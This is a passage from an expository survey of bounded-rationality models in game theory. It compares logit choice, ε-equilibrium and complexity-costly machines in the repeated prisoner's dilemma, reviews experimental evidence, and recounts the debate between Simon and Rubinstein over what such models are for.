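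Suppose someone faces two unmarked buttons, one of which pays 1 more than the other, and that c = 1. If each button is equally likely to be the better one, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time. If the left-hand button has a 60% chance of being better, the person picks it 87% of the time when it is better, but picks the right-hand button only 52% of the time when that one is better. Someone who starts out more than 73% sure which button is better always presses that one without looking.

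The formula also resolves Debreu's objection. A traveller who knows that the two buses are equally fast has no reason to treat them as separate options, so adding a second bus does not change the odds of choosing a bus over the train.

The two kinds of cost give different predictions for the prisoner's dilemma. In Matějka and McKay's model, an option that is worse in every possible circumstance has a weight of zero. Cooperating is such an option, so a player who understands the payoff table never cooperates, however hard information is to get. The model would produce the 27% only if the player did not know which button meant "defect". That might be true of confused players in the first round of an experiment, but it is an odd account of people who have read the table and had time to think. A shaky hand is not a much better explanation, since pressing the intended button is easy. Logit choice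 can therefore match observed cooperation even if neither cost causes it.

### Ignoring small gains

Radner's players ignore gains of up to some amount ε, so they tolerate mistakes of a limited size. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. When ε = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Rubinstein objected that an ε of 1 supports cooperation in a single round as well as in many. It also supports every other outcome of the single round, because neither player can gain more than 1 by switching.

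The objection has less force if players care about their average payoff per round. Defecting at the end of a 100-round game then gains only 0.01, compared with 1 in a one-round game, so an ε of 0.01 allows cooperation in the longer game but not in the shorter one. But the difficulty returns in round 100, where the player faces exactly the same choice as in the one-round game. The extra point seems negligible there only because the player has already earned 297, so a player who considered only future payoffs would defect.

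Logit players also give up small gains. With two actions, a player of precision λ loses at most about 0.28/λ on average by not choosing the best one, so every logit equilibrium of such a game is an ε-equilibrium for that ε. The reverse is not true, because an ε-equilibrium only limits the average loss. With ε = 0.3, players of the prisoner's dilemma may cooperate with any probability from 0 to 30%, whereas logit choice gives a single probability for a given λ. Logit choice also allows mistakes with large losses, though rarely.

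### Does noise count as bounded rationality?

Rubinstein wants a model of bounded rationality to describe how people reason. In the 2026 revision of his survey of such models, he calls a model in which agents violate rationality without such a description "a bad model rather than a model of bounded rationality". Quantal response equilibrium on its own fails this standard because it specifies how often players err but not how they reason.

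McKelvey and Palfrey's equilibrium may not describe limited players. It also results if the errors are real differences in taste that each player knows about and others cannot see. Such players are fully rational and only look erratic from outside. Goeree and colleagues note that economists who apply the model more commonly take this view of the noise. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so we cannot tell from choices in a single game whether the players were confused or had unusual tastes.

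Read as a theory of mistakes, the model assumes uneven abilities, since players may misjudge which of two numbers is larger yet correctly forecast how often everyone else will do so. Models of control costs and costly information at least specify the scarce resource, but they assume that a player finds the best trade-off between payoff and cost. Treating satisficing as optimal search raises the same difficulty.

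Rubinstein and Martin Osborne proposed a random choice rule that spells out a procedure. A newcomer tries each action once, or asks someone who has, and then always uses the one that turned out best. In equilibrium, the share of newcomers who settle on each action equals the share of the population already using it. The randomness comes from whom each newcomer happens to meet, not from an error term.

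In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating looks better to the newcomer only if they met a cooperator when cooperating and a defector when defecting. If a share p of the population cooperates, this happens with probability p(1 − p), which is less than p unless p is 0, so eventually nobody cooperates.

With three actions, an equilibrium can include bad choices. In one of Rubinstein's examples, two traders each hold two units of a good, and every unit is worth 1 to its holder and 3 to the other trader. Each decides how many to give away, and giving none is always best. The sampling procedure has one equilibrium in which nobody gives anything and another in which traders give none, one or two units about 52%, 28% and 20% of the time.

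Logit choice with λ = 0.5 produces nearly the same figures (51%, 31% and 19%), so an observer of this game could hardly tell the two theories apart. Their predictions differ clearly in the prisoner's dilemma, where logit players with the same λ cooperate 38% of the time and the samplers never do.

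## One game under each kind of limit, and what experiments show

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma distinguishes some of these theories. Repeated play is a harder test, because the theories differ on whether earlier rounds matter and what happens in the last round. The table compares them on a ten-round game and an endlessly repeated one. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium in every machine model, so for those models the table gives a cooperative equilibrium wherever one exists.

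| Limit | Who still optimises | Rounds 1 to 9 of ten | Round 10 | Endless play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both players | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Cap of 2 to 9 states | Whoever picks the machine | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Infinitely small cost of states | Whoever picks the machine | Defect | Defect | Defect once, then cooperate |
| Cost of 1/7 to 3 points per state | Whoever picks the machine | Defect once, then cooperate | Cooperate | Defect once, then cooperate, if a state costs under ½ a point per round |
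| Satisficing with an aspiration level of 2 points a round | Nobody | Cooperate from round 3 at the latest | Cooperate | Cooperate from round 3 at the latest |
| Logit choice in each round, λ = 1 | Both players, with errors | 27% cooperate | 27% cooperate | 27% or almost everyone |

The satisficers in the fifth row repeat any action that earned them at least 2 points and otherwise switch, a rule also called win-stay lose-shift. If one cooperates and the other defects in round 1, both defect in round 2 and cooperate from round 3 on. They treat round 10 like any other round. The owner of a machine, by contrast, compares every available machine, and logit players know exactly how often everyone errs.

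Under a cap on states, the length of the game matters because a player needs enough states to count to the last round. With nine states each, two players can cooperate throughout a game of ten rounds, but in a game of nine rounds either could defect at the end. Payoffs also affect how tight the cap must be. If defecting on a cooperator paid 5 instead of 4, a five-state machine that defects in rounds 5 and 10 would earn 31 against tit-for-tat, one point more than steady cooperation, so tit-for-tat would be an equilibrium only with a cap of four states or fewer. These models predict whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, but not what share of people will cooperate.

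### Logit choice one round at a time

Suppose logit players see the whole history and choose afresh in each of ten rounds. In round 10, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever has happened before, so each player cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^λ). In round 9 a player also has to consider round 10, but the other player's behaviour in round 10 ignores history, so the expected payoff there is the same after C as after D. The gap in round 9 is therefore also 1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the chance of cooperating is 1/(1 + e^λ) in every round.

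These players never reward cooperation or punish defection, and they don't defect more as the end approaches. Adding rounds doesn't change how they play. They cannot cooperate more than half the time, because defecting always gives a higher payoff.

The result changes if the players choose a whole strategy before play, with logit errors in that choice, and then follow it exactly. Each player chooses a round from 1 to 10 in which to defect first, or chooses never to defect first, and defects for good once anyone has defected. Postponing the first defection from round m to round m + 1 loses 1 point if the opponent first defects in round m or m + 1, and gains 2 points if the opponent waits longer. Some opponents wait too long by mistake, which makes waiting worthwhile for everyone else. With λ = 1, the equilibrium is as follows:

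| Round | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit choice in each round | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Logit choice of a strategy | over 99% | 98% | 90% | 63% | 27% | 6% |

The length of the game now matters as well. In round 1, 51% of players cooperate in a two-round game and 92% in a four-round game. However, players punish defection because no strategy on their list forgives it, not because of the noise.

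An uncertain ending can also help sustain cooperation. If another round follows each round with probability 0.9, cooperating 27% of the time regardless of history remains an equilibrium with λ = 1. In another equilibrium, players cooperate almost surely as long as both always have, and return to cooperating 27% of the time after any defection. Defecting then gains 1 point immediately and loses about 13 later, so even these error-prone players defect only about five times in a million. The folk theorem's problem of many equilibria therefore remains here despite the noise.

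Errors can also represent lasting differences between people, such as a real taste for cooperating. Each player can then use the other's past actions to help predict future ones, which gives a quite different explanation of cooperation.

### Uncertainty about the opponent

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proposed this explanation in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982). They place no limit on players' memory or calculation. They show that a player's uncertainty about the other's options, motives or behaviour can be enough for cooperation in a game of known length.

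For example, suppose each player believes there is a 1 in 3 chance that the other is committed to grim, and that otherwise the other cares only about points. A self-interested player defects in round 10. In round 9, cooperating gives up 1 point immediately, but an opponent committed to grim will then still cooperate in round 10, so defecting in that round earns 3 extra points. A 1 in 3 chance of 3 points is worth 1 point on average, which makes up for the loss. So it is an equilibrium for self-interested players to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

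A smaller chance that a player is committed also works, because cooperating is evidence of commitment. If the chance is 1 in 9, self-interested players cooperate for seven rounds and then cooperate in round 8 with probability 1/4. Counting both types, a player cooperates in round 8 with probability 1/9 + 8/9 × 1/4 = 1/3. A player who cooperates in that round is committed with probability (1/9)/(1/3) = 1/3, which is just enough to support cooperation in round 9. If the chance is 1 in 27, cooperation is certain for five rounds. Each further division by 3 removes two more rounds, however long the game is, so in a game of 100 rounds a chance of 1 in 27 supports 95 rounds of certain cooperation.

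These players calculate much more than a person who follows grim. The explanation is therefore an alternative to bounded rationality, although the committed players may be people who follow a simple rule.

### People who know the last round

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, pooled the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 matches of four or eight rounds, with the same payoffs throughout. The students knew the length of each match and changed partners at random after it. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a player who defected on a cooperator got 63 and the cooperator got 22. In the difficult version, they got 87 and 5.

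To compare such games, they calculate how likely a player must think it is that the opponent plays grim, and not always defect, for grim to be at least as good a choice as always defecting. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0, let g be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating with a defector. The break-even belief over T rounds is

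ℓ / ((T − 1) + ℓ − g).

With the payoffs used throughout this text (g = ℓ = 0.5), the break-even belief is 1/18 for ten rounds, 1/6 for four and 1/2 for two. A longer game increases the gain from finding a cooperative partner, while a player who meets a defector still has only one bad round.

The cooperation rates below come from matches 16 to 30.

| Version | Rounds | Break-even belief | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in the last round |
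|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 1.00 | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 0.41 | 57% | 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 0.41 | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | 88% | 3% |

Logit choice in each round does not fit these figures, because no value of λ yields 88% in round 1 or a fall from 88% to 3% within a match.

A limit on counting also explains the results poorly. If people could not count to eight, they would have kept cooperating in round 8, and hardly anyone did. The students could look up the whole history of play, so the experiment does not show that they could have counted in their heads, but that kind of help is common outside laboratories too.

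The two middle rows of the table are informative because Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the break-even beliefs would match. Backward induction takes twice as many steps in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round one. If the length of the reasoning kept people cooperating, the eight-round game should have had more cooperation in round 1. With a cap of four states, we would also expect a difference, because the cap allows steady cooperation in the eight-round game but not in the four-round one. Over the whole experiment, the round 1 cooperation rates did not differ significantly.

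#### Learning to defect at the right time

Inexperienced players often defect, return to cooperation and defect again. With practice they come to cooperate until a chosen round, or until someone defects, and then defect for the rest of the game. Embrey and colleagues call this a threshold strategy. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play consistent with such a strategy rose from 57% in the first match to 89% in the last. The share also rose in every earlier experiment for which the researchers had data, including Andreoni and Miller's ten-round experiment of 1993, where it went from 29% to 79%.

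Earlier researchers disagreed about whether people learn to cooperate or to defect because experience has both effects. As beginners stop defecting at random, they cooperate more in the early rounds, but pairs who establish cooperation end it sooner. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier with every ten matches. After thirty matches it still had not reached round 1, although backward induction to that round can be done quickly on paper.

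Satisficers who play win-stay lose-shift would return to cooperation after both players defect, which experienced people rarely do in games of known length. Radner's idea that players ignore small gains fits their play better. In the easy eight-round game, the various strategies had similar expected payoffs, so people who defected a round or two late lost little.

Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model in which people choose whole strategies by logit and update their beliefs about others after each match. The model reproduces the rise of cooperation in early rounds and its decline in late ones. In simulations of 1,000 matches, cooperation in round 1 stays above 80% in the easy eight-round game and falls below 10% in the other three. The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has 11 to 15 free parameters for each person, estimated from at most 240 choices. The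 model's form, which combines noise in choosing a plan with beliefs that change with experience, matters more than its fit.

Any logit equilibrium also requires players to expect the right amount of cooperation from others. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects what they expected the other player to do. Their beliefs were mostly accurate, but in games of known length they expected too much cooperation in the late rounds. Someone who makes this mistake defects too late, which would slow the decline of cooperation.

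Uncertainty about the opponent's type fits the main pattern in the data well: cooperation holds steady, then collapses near the end. It fits the learning less well, because the 1982 model is static and people's beliefs shifted a good deal from match to match. Embrey and colleagues looked for committed types directly and found nobody who cooperated unconditionally. Even the most cooperative subject defected at least 34 times. Some subjects may still have been committed to a conditional rule such as tit-for-tat. Removing the most cooperative people from the simulations made cooperation unravel only slightly faster.

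#### No sign of business cards

Embrey and colleagues found systematic use of only three kinds of strategy: threshold strategies, tit-for-tat, and a suspicious tit-for-tat that opens with defection. Players who exchanged random strings, as in the proof of Neyman's theorem, would cooperate about half the time in the opening rounds and much more in the middle, but experienced people cooperate most at the start. The games are also so short that they leave little room for the exchange, so the theorem cannot explain why people cooperate in these experiments.

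### People who do not know when the game will end

Experimenters imitate endless play by giving each match a fixed, known chance of continuing after every round. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) combined data from 15 papers, three of which covered only single-round games, for a total of 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. They then estimated how often people would cooperate in round 1 of a game with g and ℓ equal to 0.5, the payoffs used here.

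| Chance of another round | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Experienced people respond strongly to the chance of another round, while beginners hardly respond to it. Logit choice that ignores history matches the 20% in the last column when λ is about 1.4, but the same λ also predicts 20% in the two cells below.

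Standard theory, which puts no limits on the players, correctly predicts where people cooperate more. Grim against itself is an equilibrium in this game if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. Across all the payoffs in the data, people in their seventh match cooperated in the first round 49% of the time where cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14% of the time where it could not. But even where it could be an equilibrium, people defected about half the time, and the cooperation rate varied widely between games.

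The break-even belief explains more of this variation. With these payoffs it is (1 − δ)/(2δ), where δ is the chance of another round. At δ = 0.9 it is 1/18, the same as for a match known to last ten rounds, because a match then lasts ten rounds on average. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that cooperation becomes common only when this belief is low, so that cooperating is the better choice even for someone who has serious doubts about the other player. Players have no such doubts in an equilibrium of machines, because each knows which machine, or which mixture of machines, the other is using.

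Cooperation depends on whether players know which round is last, as well as on the length of the game. In a 2005 experiment by Dal Bó, people cooperated more when matches ended at random than when matches had a known length equal to the average length of the random ones. Cooperation typically collapses near the end only in games with a known last round.

#### Few states, and which ones

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked subjects to state their strategies rather than inferring them from choices. Most of the stated strategies were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim, none of which needs more than two states. The mix changed with the payoffs and the chance of another round.

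This seems to support models with small machines, but it does not show that people are unable to use larger ones. In a 2012 experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer sometimes changed a player's action at random, so a single defection could be an accident. Most people then used strategies more complicated than tit-for-tat, such as waiting for two or three defections before punishing. A fixed cap on machine size would not rise when a more complicated strategy became useful. The result fits more naturally with a model in which people weigh the added complexity of a better strategy against its benefit.

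Rubinstein's 1986 model, which gives players an infinitely small penalty for complexity, matches experiments less well. It leaves only two patterns of play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, constant defection and taking turns as the lone defector. Experiments whose payoffs ruled out steady cooperation but allowed taking turns found only some signs of turn-taking. Where steady cooperation is an equilibrium, people either cooperate steadily or defect.

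Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) give randomness a larger role in explaining the same kind of data. In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, they reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of people. Defectors nearly always defect. Cautious and strong cooperators differ in how often they cooperate in round 1, but both then play "semi-grim" strategies, cooperating with a high probability after mutual cooperation, a low one after mutual defection, and the same intermediate one after either player has defected alone.

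Such a strategy is random but depends on the last round. It therefore combines the noise of round-by-round logit choice, which has no memory, with the memory of Rubinstein's machines, which are deterministic. People's stated strategies may also differ from statistical estimates of them, because a person can describe a clear rule and still follow it unreliably.

### What people pay to avoid a complicated rule

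Models with a cost of states assume the size of that cost. Oprea measured it in *What Makes a Rule Complex?* with 275 subjects, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2019. The subjects followed 14 rules written as machines. For each rule, they saw 20 random letters, one at a time, and after each typed the letter the rule required. One rule, with the same structure as grim, was to type x until b appeared and then type y for ever.

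Afterwards, participants chose between repeating a rule and typing the same letter over and over for $2. Oprea recorded the smallest payment for which they would repeat the rule instead. The amount above $2 is the cost of the rule.

| Rule | States | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure as grim | 2 | $0.69 |
| Same structure as tit-for-tat | 2 | $1.00 |
| Counts to three, then switches | 4 | $1.23 |
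| Most complicated four-state rule that has no shortcut | 4 | $1.73 |
| Four-state version of a two-state rule | 4 | $1.79 |

An extra state costs subjects about 24 cents on average, a noticeable amount given that they earned about $20 for the whole session. This supports the basic idea of charging for states. Just under 10% of subjects would pay nothing to avoid the average rule, while others would pay a large part of their expected earnings.

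Other results fit the theory less neatly. An extra transition costs about half as much as an extra state, which supports Banks and Sundaram's proposal to count transitions as well. Grim costs less than tit-for-tat, though both have two states, because it requires no attention once it reaches its final state.

Counting is easy for people. The rule that counts to three costs 50 cents less than the other four-state rule without a shortcut, and Oprea estimates that people treat it roughly like a rule with two states. They seem to keep a tally instead of passing through separate states. This is a problem for explanations of cooperation that rely on the difficulty of counting rounds, because people apparently find counting much easier than a machine that needs another state for each round.

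Practice also lowers the cost of following a rule. Subjects who repeated one of the most complicated rules ten times would then pay about 48 cents less to avoid it, a reduction equivalent to two states. Changing only the letters of the rule halved this reduction. A theory with a fixed cost per state does not account for this effect of practice.

The subjects in these experiments were not playing a game and did not choose their own rules. In *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, Banovetz and Oprea (2022) let people choose their own procedure in a task where they had to learn which option paid better. Most used simpler rules than the best one, with fewer states to track. When a computer tracked the states for them, they switched to the best rule despite its complexity. So the effort of tracking states had affected their choices, and finding the best rule had not been the main obstacle. Oprea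 also cites a 2014 experiment by Jones, who altered the prisoner's dilemma so that any cooperative strategy needed more states, and people cooperated less.

### Threats that people keep

If people dropped states they did not expect to use, as Rubinstein's players do, some would replace grim or tit-for-tat with always cooperate. Embrey and colleagues found nobody who did this in games of known length. In the 2019 study of stated strategies, tit-for-tat and grim were among the three most common.

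Oprea's last rule in the table has four states but always produces the same letters as a rule with two. Subjects could have saved themselves trouble by noticing this, but they valued it like any other four-state rule and would pay 79 cents more to avoid it than to avoid the two-state version. If people don't remove states that could never make a difference, they probably don't remove states that make no difference against one particular opponent.

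People also attribute threats to others. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, subjects saw records of play and built small machines to explain them. Some records fit several strategies equally well. Unbroken cooperation, for example, fits both "grim" and "always cooperate". In these cases, subjects tended to infer a strategy that punishes rather than the smallest machine that fit.

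This is still not a clean test of Rubinstein's argument, because threats in a laboratory seldom go unused. In a ten-round game, grim earns 9 points against someone who always defects, and always cooperating earns 0. If one opponent in ten always defects, grim's second state, which punishes defection, adds 0.9 points per match on average. In the easy eight-round game, 12% of experienced players still defected in round 1. The punishing state is therefore worth having unless the penalty for each extra state is large, and the same is true in evolutionary models with a steady supply of newcomers.

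Rubinstein's players know which machine they face, so the test would have to give people the same knowledge. An experimenter could match each person with a computer that plays grim, show them its rule, and let them choose between grim and always cooperate, with a small fee for grim's extra state. Most would probably save the fee, since the computer would cooperate with them whether or not they could punish it. It is harder to predict whether two people playing each other would also give up the threat to save the fee, when each knows that the other can see it disappear.

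## Simon and Rubinstein on what such models are for

Rubinstein did not mean his 1986 model to predict what people do, so it would not count against the model if people kept their threats in such an experiment. Simon read a draft of Rubinstein's 1998 book and told him that he found "much to disagree with". In the book's last chapter, Rubinstein printed extracts from Simon's letters of 2 December 1996 and 7 February 1997, along with his own reply.

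### Simon's objections

Simon's first complaint was that the draft contained almost no facts, apart from some experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Instead he found remarks such as "a casual observation". His scientific training made him ask "How do you know?" of any such remark, and physics and biology had taught him that casual impressions are a poor foundation for theory. He had felt the same about the founding book of game theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and had concluded from it that economists needed a different framework and method to explain people who try to outguess each other.

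Second, he thought Rubinstein wrote as if little had happened since the 1950s. Psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence had spent those decades studying how people solve problems, and had written computer programs that simulate human thinking in considerable detail. Simon regarded these programs as fully formal theories. Mathematicians can rarely solve them on paper and have to run them instead, but he noted that physicists faced the same difficulty. He admitted that little of this research dealt with economic behaviour, but did not see that as a reason to ignore it.

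His third objection was about priorities. "At the moment we don't need more models," he wrote. He thought economists needed evidence to show which models were worth building. He wanted a few mechanisms that, combined with a lot of knowledge about circumstances, would explain what actually happens rather than everything a theorist can imagine happening.

### Rubinstein's four purposes

Rubinstein replied to the third objection first, because he considered it the most important. He listed four things that economic models might be for:

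1. predicting behaviour;
2. advising people on what to do;
3. sharpening economists' intuitions about complicated situations;
4. establishing links between the concepts and statements that people use when they think about economic situations.

Rubinstein thought that Simon assumed the first two purposes, while his own book pursued the fourth. He compared economic models to those of mathematical logic, which neither predict how people use words like "true" nor teach people to think correctly.

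Rubinstein's example was Harold Hotelling's model of vendors on a main street. Customers live evenly along the street and walk to the nearer of two vendors. If the vendors stand 30% and 70% of the way along, each gets half the customers. If the first vendor moves to the 60% point, that vendor gets everyone up to the midpoint between the two, or 65% of customers. Either vendor can gain by moving closer to the other, until both stand in the centre. Real vendors have other motives and often stand elsewhere, but he thought it useful to know exactly how the desire for customers pushes them to the middle.

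Rubinstein's 1986 result has the same form. It links a slight preference for simple strategies to the loss of unused threats, but it is not a claim that real people have this preference or lose their threats. He even took this view of satisficing, which interested him because it sounds like a reasonable part of how people decide, whether or not anyone has shown that it is common.

On the second objection, Rubinstein admitted that he did not know the psychological literature well. He also said that programs may imitate people successfully but are inconvenient for proving theorems. That inconvenience explains why a theorist would avoid them, but it does not answer Simon, who had already argued that a theory can be worth having even if nobody can solve it on paper.

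### Two lists of questions

Each man also listed the questions that research on bounded rationality should answer. Simon based his list on Rubinstein's.

| Subject | Rubinstein | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning procedures | How are different procedures related to each other? | Which procedures do people use, and why? How do their social surroundings and history affect them? Could people use others? How do computers in business change them? |
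| Standard economic models | How sensitive are they to elements of bounded rationality? | What are the economic consequences of people using these procedures and not others? Where do current models go wrong about reasoning? |
| Economic institutions | Do procedures explain why institutions exist? | Which psychological and social mechanisms explain their existence and structure? |

A theorist can answer Rubinstein's first question, but not Simon's, without observing anyone. For example, a theorist can prove that a best response never needs more states than the opponent's machine has, because this is a claim about how strategies are related.

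The two lists nearly coincide on institutions, which is awkward for Rubinstein. He suggests in his introduction that standard contracts and legal procedures exist partly to make decisions simpler. A model can show that this reason is possible, but establishing that it is the actual one requires facts about contracts. He also says there that models should help explain phenomena that economists could not otherwise explain. Explanation is not among his four purposes, and it depends on facts much more than the fourth purpose does.

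### Can a model that predicts nothing be wrong?

Simon's argument has three premises: economic theory should describe what happens in the world, it can do so only if its assumptions about how people reason are roughly true, and nobody can establish such assumptions by reflection alone. If all three are right, economists need careful observation before they need more models.

Milton Friedman's "as if" argument is a reply to the second premise, but Rubinstein did not use it. He wrote that unrealistic assumptions would disturb him much less if economic models were "miraculous machines" for finding empirical regularities, but he doubted that they were. He therefore thought economists should examine whether assumptions, as well as conclusions, are plausible. For his own work, he rejected the first premise instead.

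No experiment can refute a theorem about players who choose the smaller of two equally good machines. But a model of such players can still fail if its mathematics is wrong, or a little too general, as Rubinstein's proposition about messages in the stopping game was.

The link a model establishes may also be narrower than it sounds. "Players who dislike complexity give up their threats" is true if complexity means the size of a player's own machine. In Eliaz's model, where players dislike complicated forecasts, they can keep their threats and cooperate in every round. Eliaz corrected the impression left by another theorist without using any data.

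Evidence matters when a formal term is supposed to stand for an everyday idea. Rubinstein asks that the basic parts of a model be stated in language close to what people use. In his model, a complex strategy is one with many states. But Oprea's subjects found a four-state counting rule about as easy as a two-state rule. If "complex" means hard to follow, the number of states is only a rough measure of it, and the model is partly about something other than difficulty.

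### What makes an assumption natural

Rubinstein judges a model by whether its concepts are natural and lead to interesting conclusions. He pointed out that philosophers study notions such as "good" and "fair" without experiments, although they do consider how people use the words. The comparison works for the meaning of a word like "threat", which a competent speaker knows, but less well for reasoning procedures, because people can be wrong about how they reason.

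The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who reviewed the book in 1999, admired its mathematics and thought robotics researchers could use parts of it. But he was "flabbergasted" that Rubinstein developed his models so carefully yet cared so little whether their basic ideas were truer than those in newspaper editorials.

Naturalness is also too weak a test for choosing between models. A limit on the number of states and penalties for states, transitions or complicated forecasts all sound reasonable, but they lead to quite different behaviour in the same game. In his introduction, Rubinstein considers the idea that rationality is a discipline for the modeller more than a claim about people, and that theorists who give it up face an infinite number of plausible models and "a strong sense of arbitrariness".

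Rubinstein conceded to Simon that departures from the rational model must rest on some empirical or experimental observation of people's basic motives, because so many departures are possible. But he wanted evidence only for a model's basic ingredients and saw no need for the detailed simulations that Simon recommended. They still disagreed about how much evidence a theorist needs and what a finished model should do.

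In a review of Rubinstein's book for the *Journal of Economics*, Abdolkarim Sadrieh of the University of Bonn called Rubinstein's approach "conjectural" and Simon's "behavioral". Sadrieh noted that not every behavioral model has been tested either, but unlike conjectural models, they are offered for testing and would have to be given up if they failed.

Daniel Friedman thought that Simon had the stronger case, and that Rubinstein had defended himself as a mathematician rather than as a scientist. But in his review of Rubinstein's book, he added that the book might serve Simon's purpose indirectly, because empirical work is more likely to succeed when researchers have a wider range of models to draw on.

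Oprea's experiment supports Friedman's point. To measure how much people dislike complicated rules, Oprea needed a definition of a rule and some way to vary its complexity, and the theory of machines provided both. Simon thought economists already had enough models of this kind, but Oprea relied on them to produce the kind of fact that Simon said economists lacked.

Other evidence favours Simon more clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, citing a 2011 study by Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, warns that even tit-for-tat may demand too much memory when people play it in a group of moderate size. Tit-for-tat needs two states against one partner, but someone who meets ten partners in an irregular order has to remember each one's last move, and a single machine needs 2^10, or 1,024, states for that. A strategy that is simple in a two-player model can therefore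 be hard to use in a larger group. The encyclopedia concludes that such models may not be simple enough to describe how people come to cooperate.

But the record supports Simon's programme only in part. Standard theory, which assumes players with unlimited computing ability, predicts fairly well which repeated games produce more cooperation. Rubinstein wrote in 1998 that he could hardly name any economic work without the assumption of full rationality whose results were as rich as those of the standard models. The learning model that Embrey and colleagues simulated comes closer to what Simon asked for but has many free parameters.

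### Did game theorists borrow only the name?

In *Simplifying Herbert Simon* (2005), the historian of economics Esther-Mirjam Sent argues that later economists borrowed Simon's term for a purpose he opposed. She says Simon wanted an alternative to mainstream economics, which he thought was not serious about the foundations of rationality, whereas later economists used bounded rationality to strengthen the mainstream. Her two examples are the macroeconomist Thomas Sargent, who published *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* in 1993, and Aumann, who encouraged game theorists to model boundedly rational players. In her account, such players let game theorists reach solutions that they want but cannot get from fully rational players.

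Neyman's work on games of known length fits this description well, because a cap on memory restores the cooperation that game theorists wanted to explain. Rubinstein's 1986 paper fits less well, because the limit it places on players removes steady cooperation, but it also narrowed the folk theorem's set of equilibria, as many theorists wanted.

Rubinstein also kept part of Simon's programme, since he insisted on describing how people reason, which is close to Simon's procedural rationality. He left out the demand to find out which procedures people use. Sent holds that histories of economics are constructed, like economics itself, so which of these two parts was central to Simon's programme is partly a matter of judgement.

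A related charge is that the players in these models still optimise when they select a machine. Lipman (1991) begins *How to Decide How to Decide How to* with the objection that it seems inconsistent to describe limited people as choosing the best possible decision procedure. If choosing a procedure is itself hard, they need a procedure for that too, and so on without end. Sadrieh raises a similar problem about Osborne and Rubinstein's sampling equilibrium. It takes as much calculation to find as an ordinary equilibrium, so it is unclear why players would solve one problem and not the other.

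Aumann's *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995), a survey that goes back to a lecture he gave in 1986, accepts the facts that Simon insisted on. The printed lecture begins by observing that most people, including economists and computer scientists, do not look through all their options and consciously pick the best, and that most could not do so even if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three further objections from the survey: experiments contradict the assumptions of rational decision theory, they contradict its predictions, and some of its conclusions seem unreasonable even as advice. Aumann saw no unified theory that could replace rational decision theory. He attributes the growing interest in bounded rationality largely to computer science, since anyone who writes a program has to spell out every step.

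Aumann (2008), in *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, answers by distinguishing "act rationality" from "rule rationality". He explains that people do not consciously maximise in each act, but develop rules that usually, but not always, lead to the best outcome. Evolution and experience select the rules, so nobody has to compare all the machines.

Suppose a person uses the same rule in all their dealings, some of which last ten rounds and others only one, and everyone else plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat earns the person 30 points in a long game and 3 in a short one, while always defecting earns 13 and 4. Tit-for-tat is the better rule as long as fewer than 17 in 18 dealings last a single round. Someone who follows it gives up a point in every short game, which looks like a mistake if that game is considered alone. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money,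 and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People who reject a low offer may be doing something similar, since refusing loses them money in an anonymous experiment, but the habit of not letting others take advantage is useful elsewhere.

The weak point of this defence is its assumption that the person uses one rule for everything. A slightly finer rule, which defects whenever there is only one round, would earn more. A theorist who can describe the situation in any way can make almost any behaviour look like a good rule. Aumann's idea therefore needs facts about which situations people treat as the same, the kind of facts Simon wanted economists to collect. The idea also does little to help Rubinstein, who excluded evolutionary models from his book because their agents do not deliberate and he was interested in people who do.

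### Rubinstein's later view

In 1999 Rubinstein reviewed one of Simon's last books, *An Empirically Based Microeconomics*, for the *Journal of Economic Literature*. He was harsher about his own field than he had been in his reply to Simon. He wrote that economic theory was in "a methodological mess" because its models do not resemble the world, its assumptions are easy to refute and its predictions usually fail. He praised Simon for asking what the theory is meant to accomplish, a question few economists asked.

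But he thought the book lacked a chapter with a worked example that starts with data on how people reason and ends with a valuable conclusion about economics. He also noticed that Simon admired Adam Smith, whose contributions rested on little more than casual observation. He wanted to know whether theorists could go on building formal models if they replaced the rational player with a more realistic one. He did not feel that Simon had answered him.

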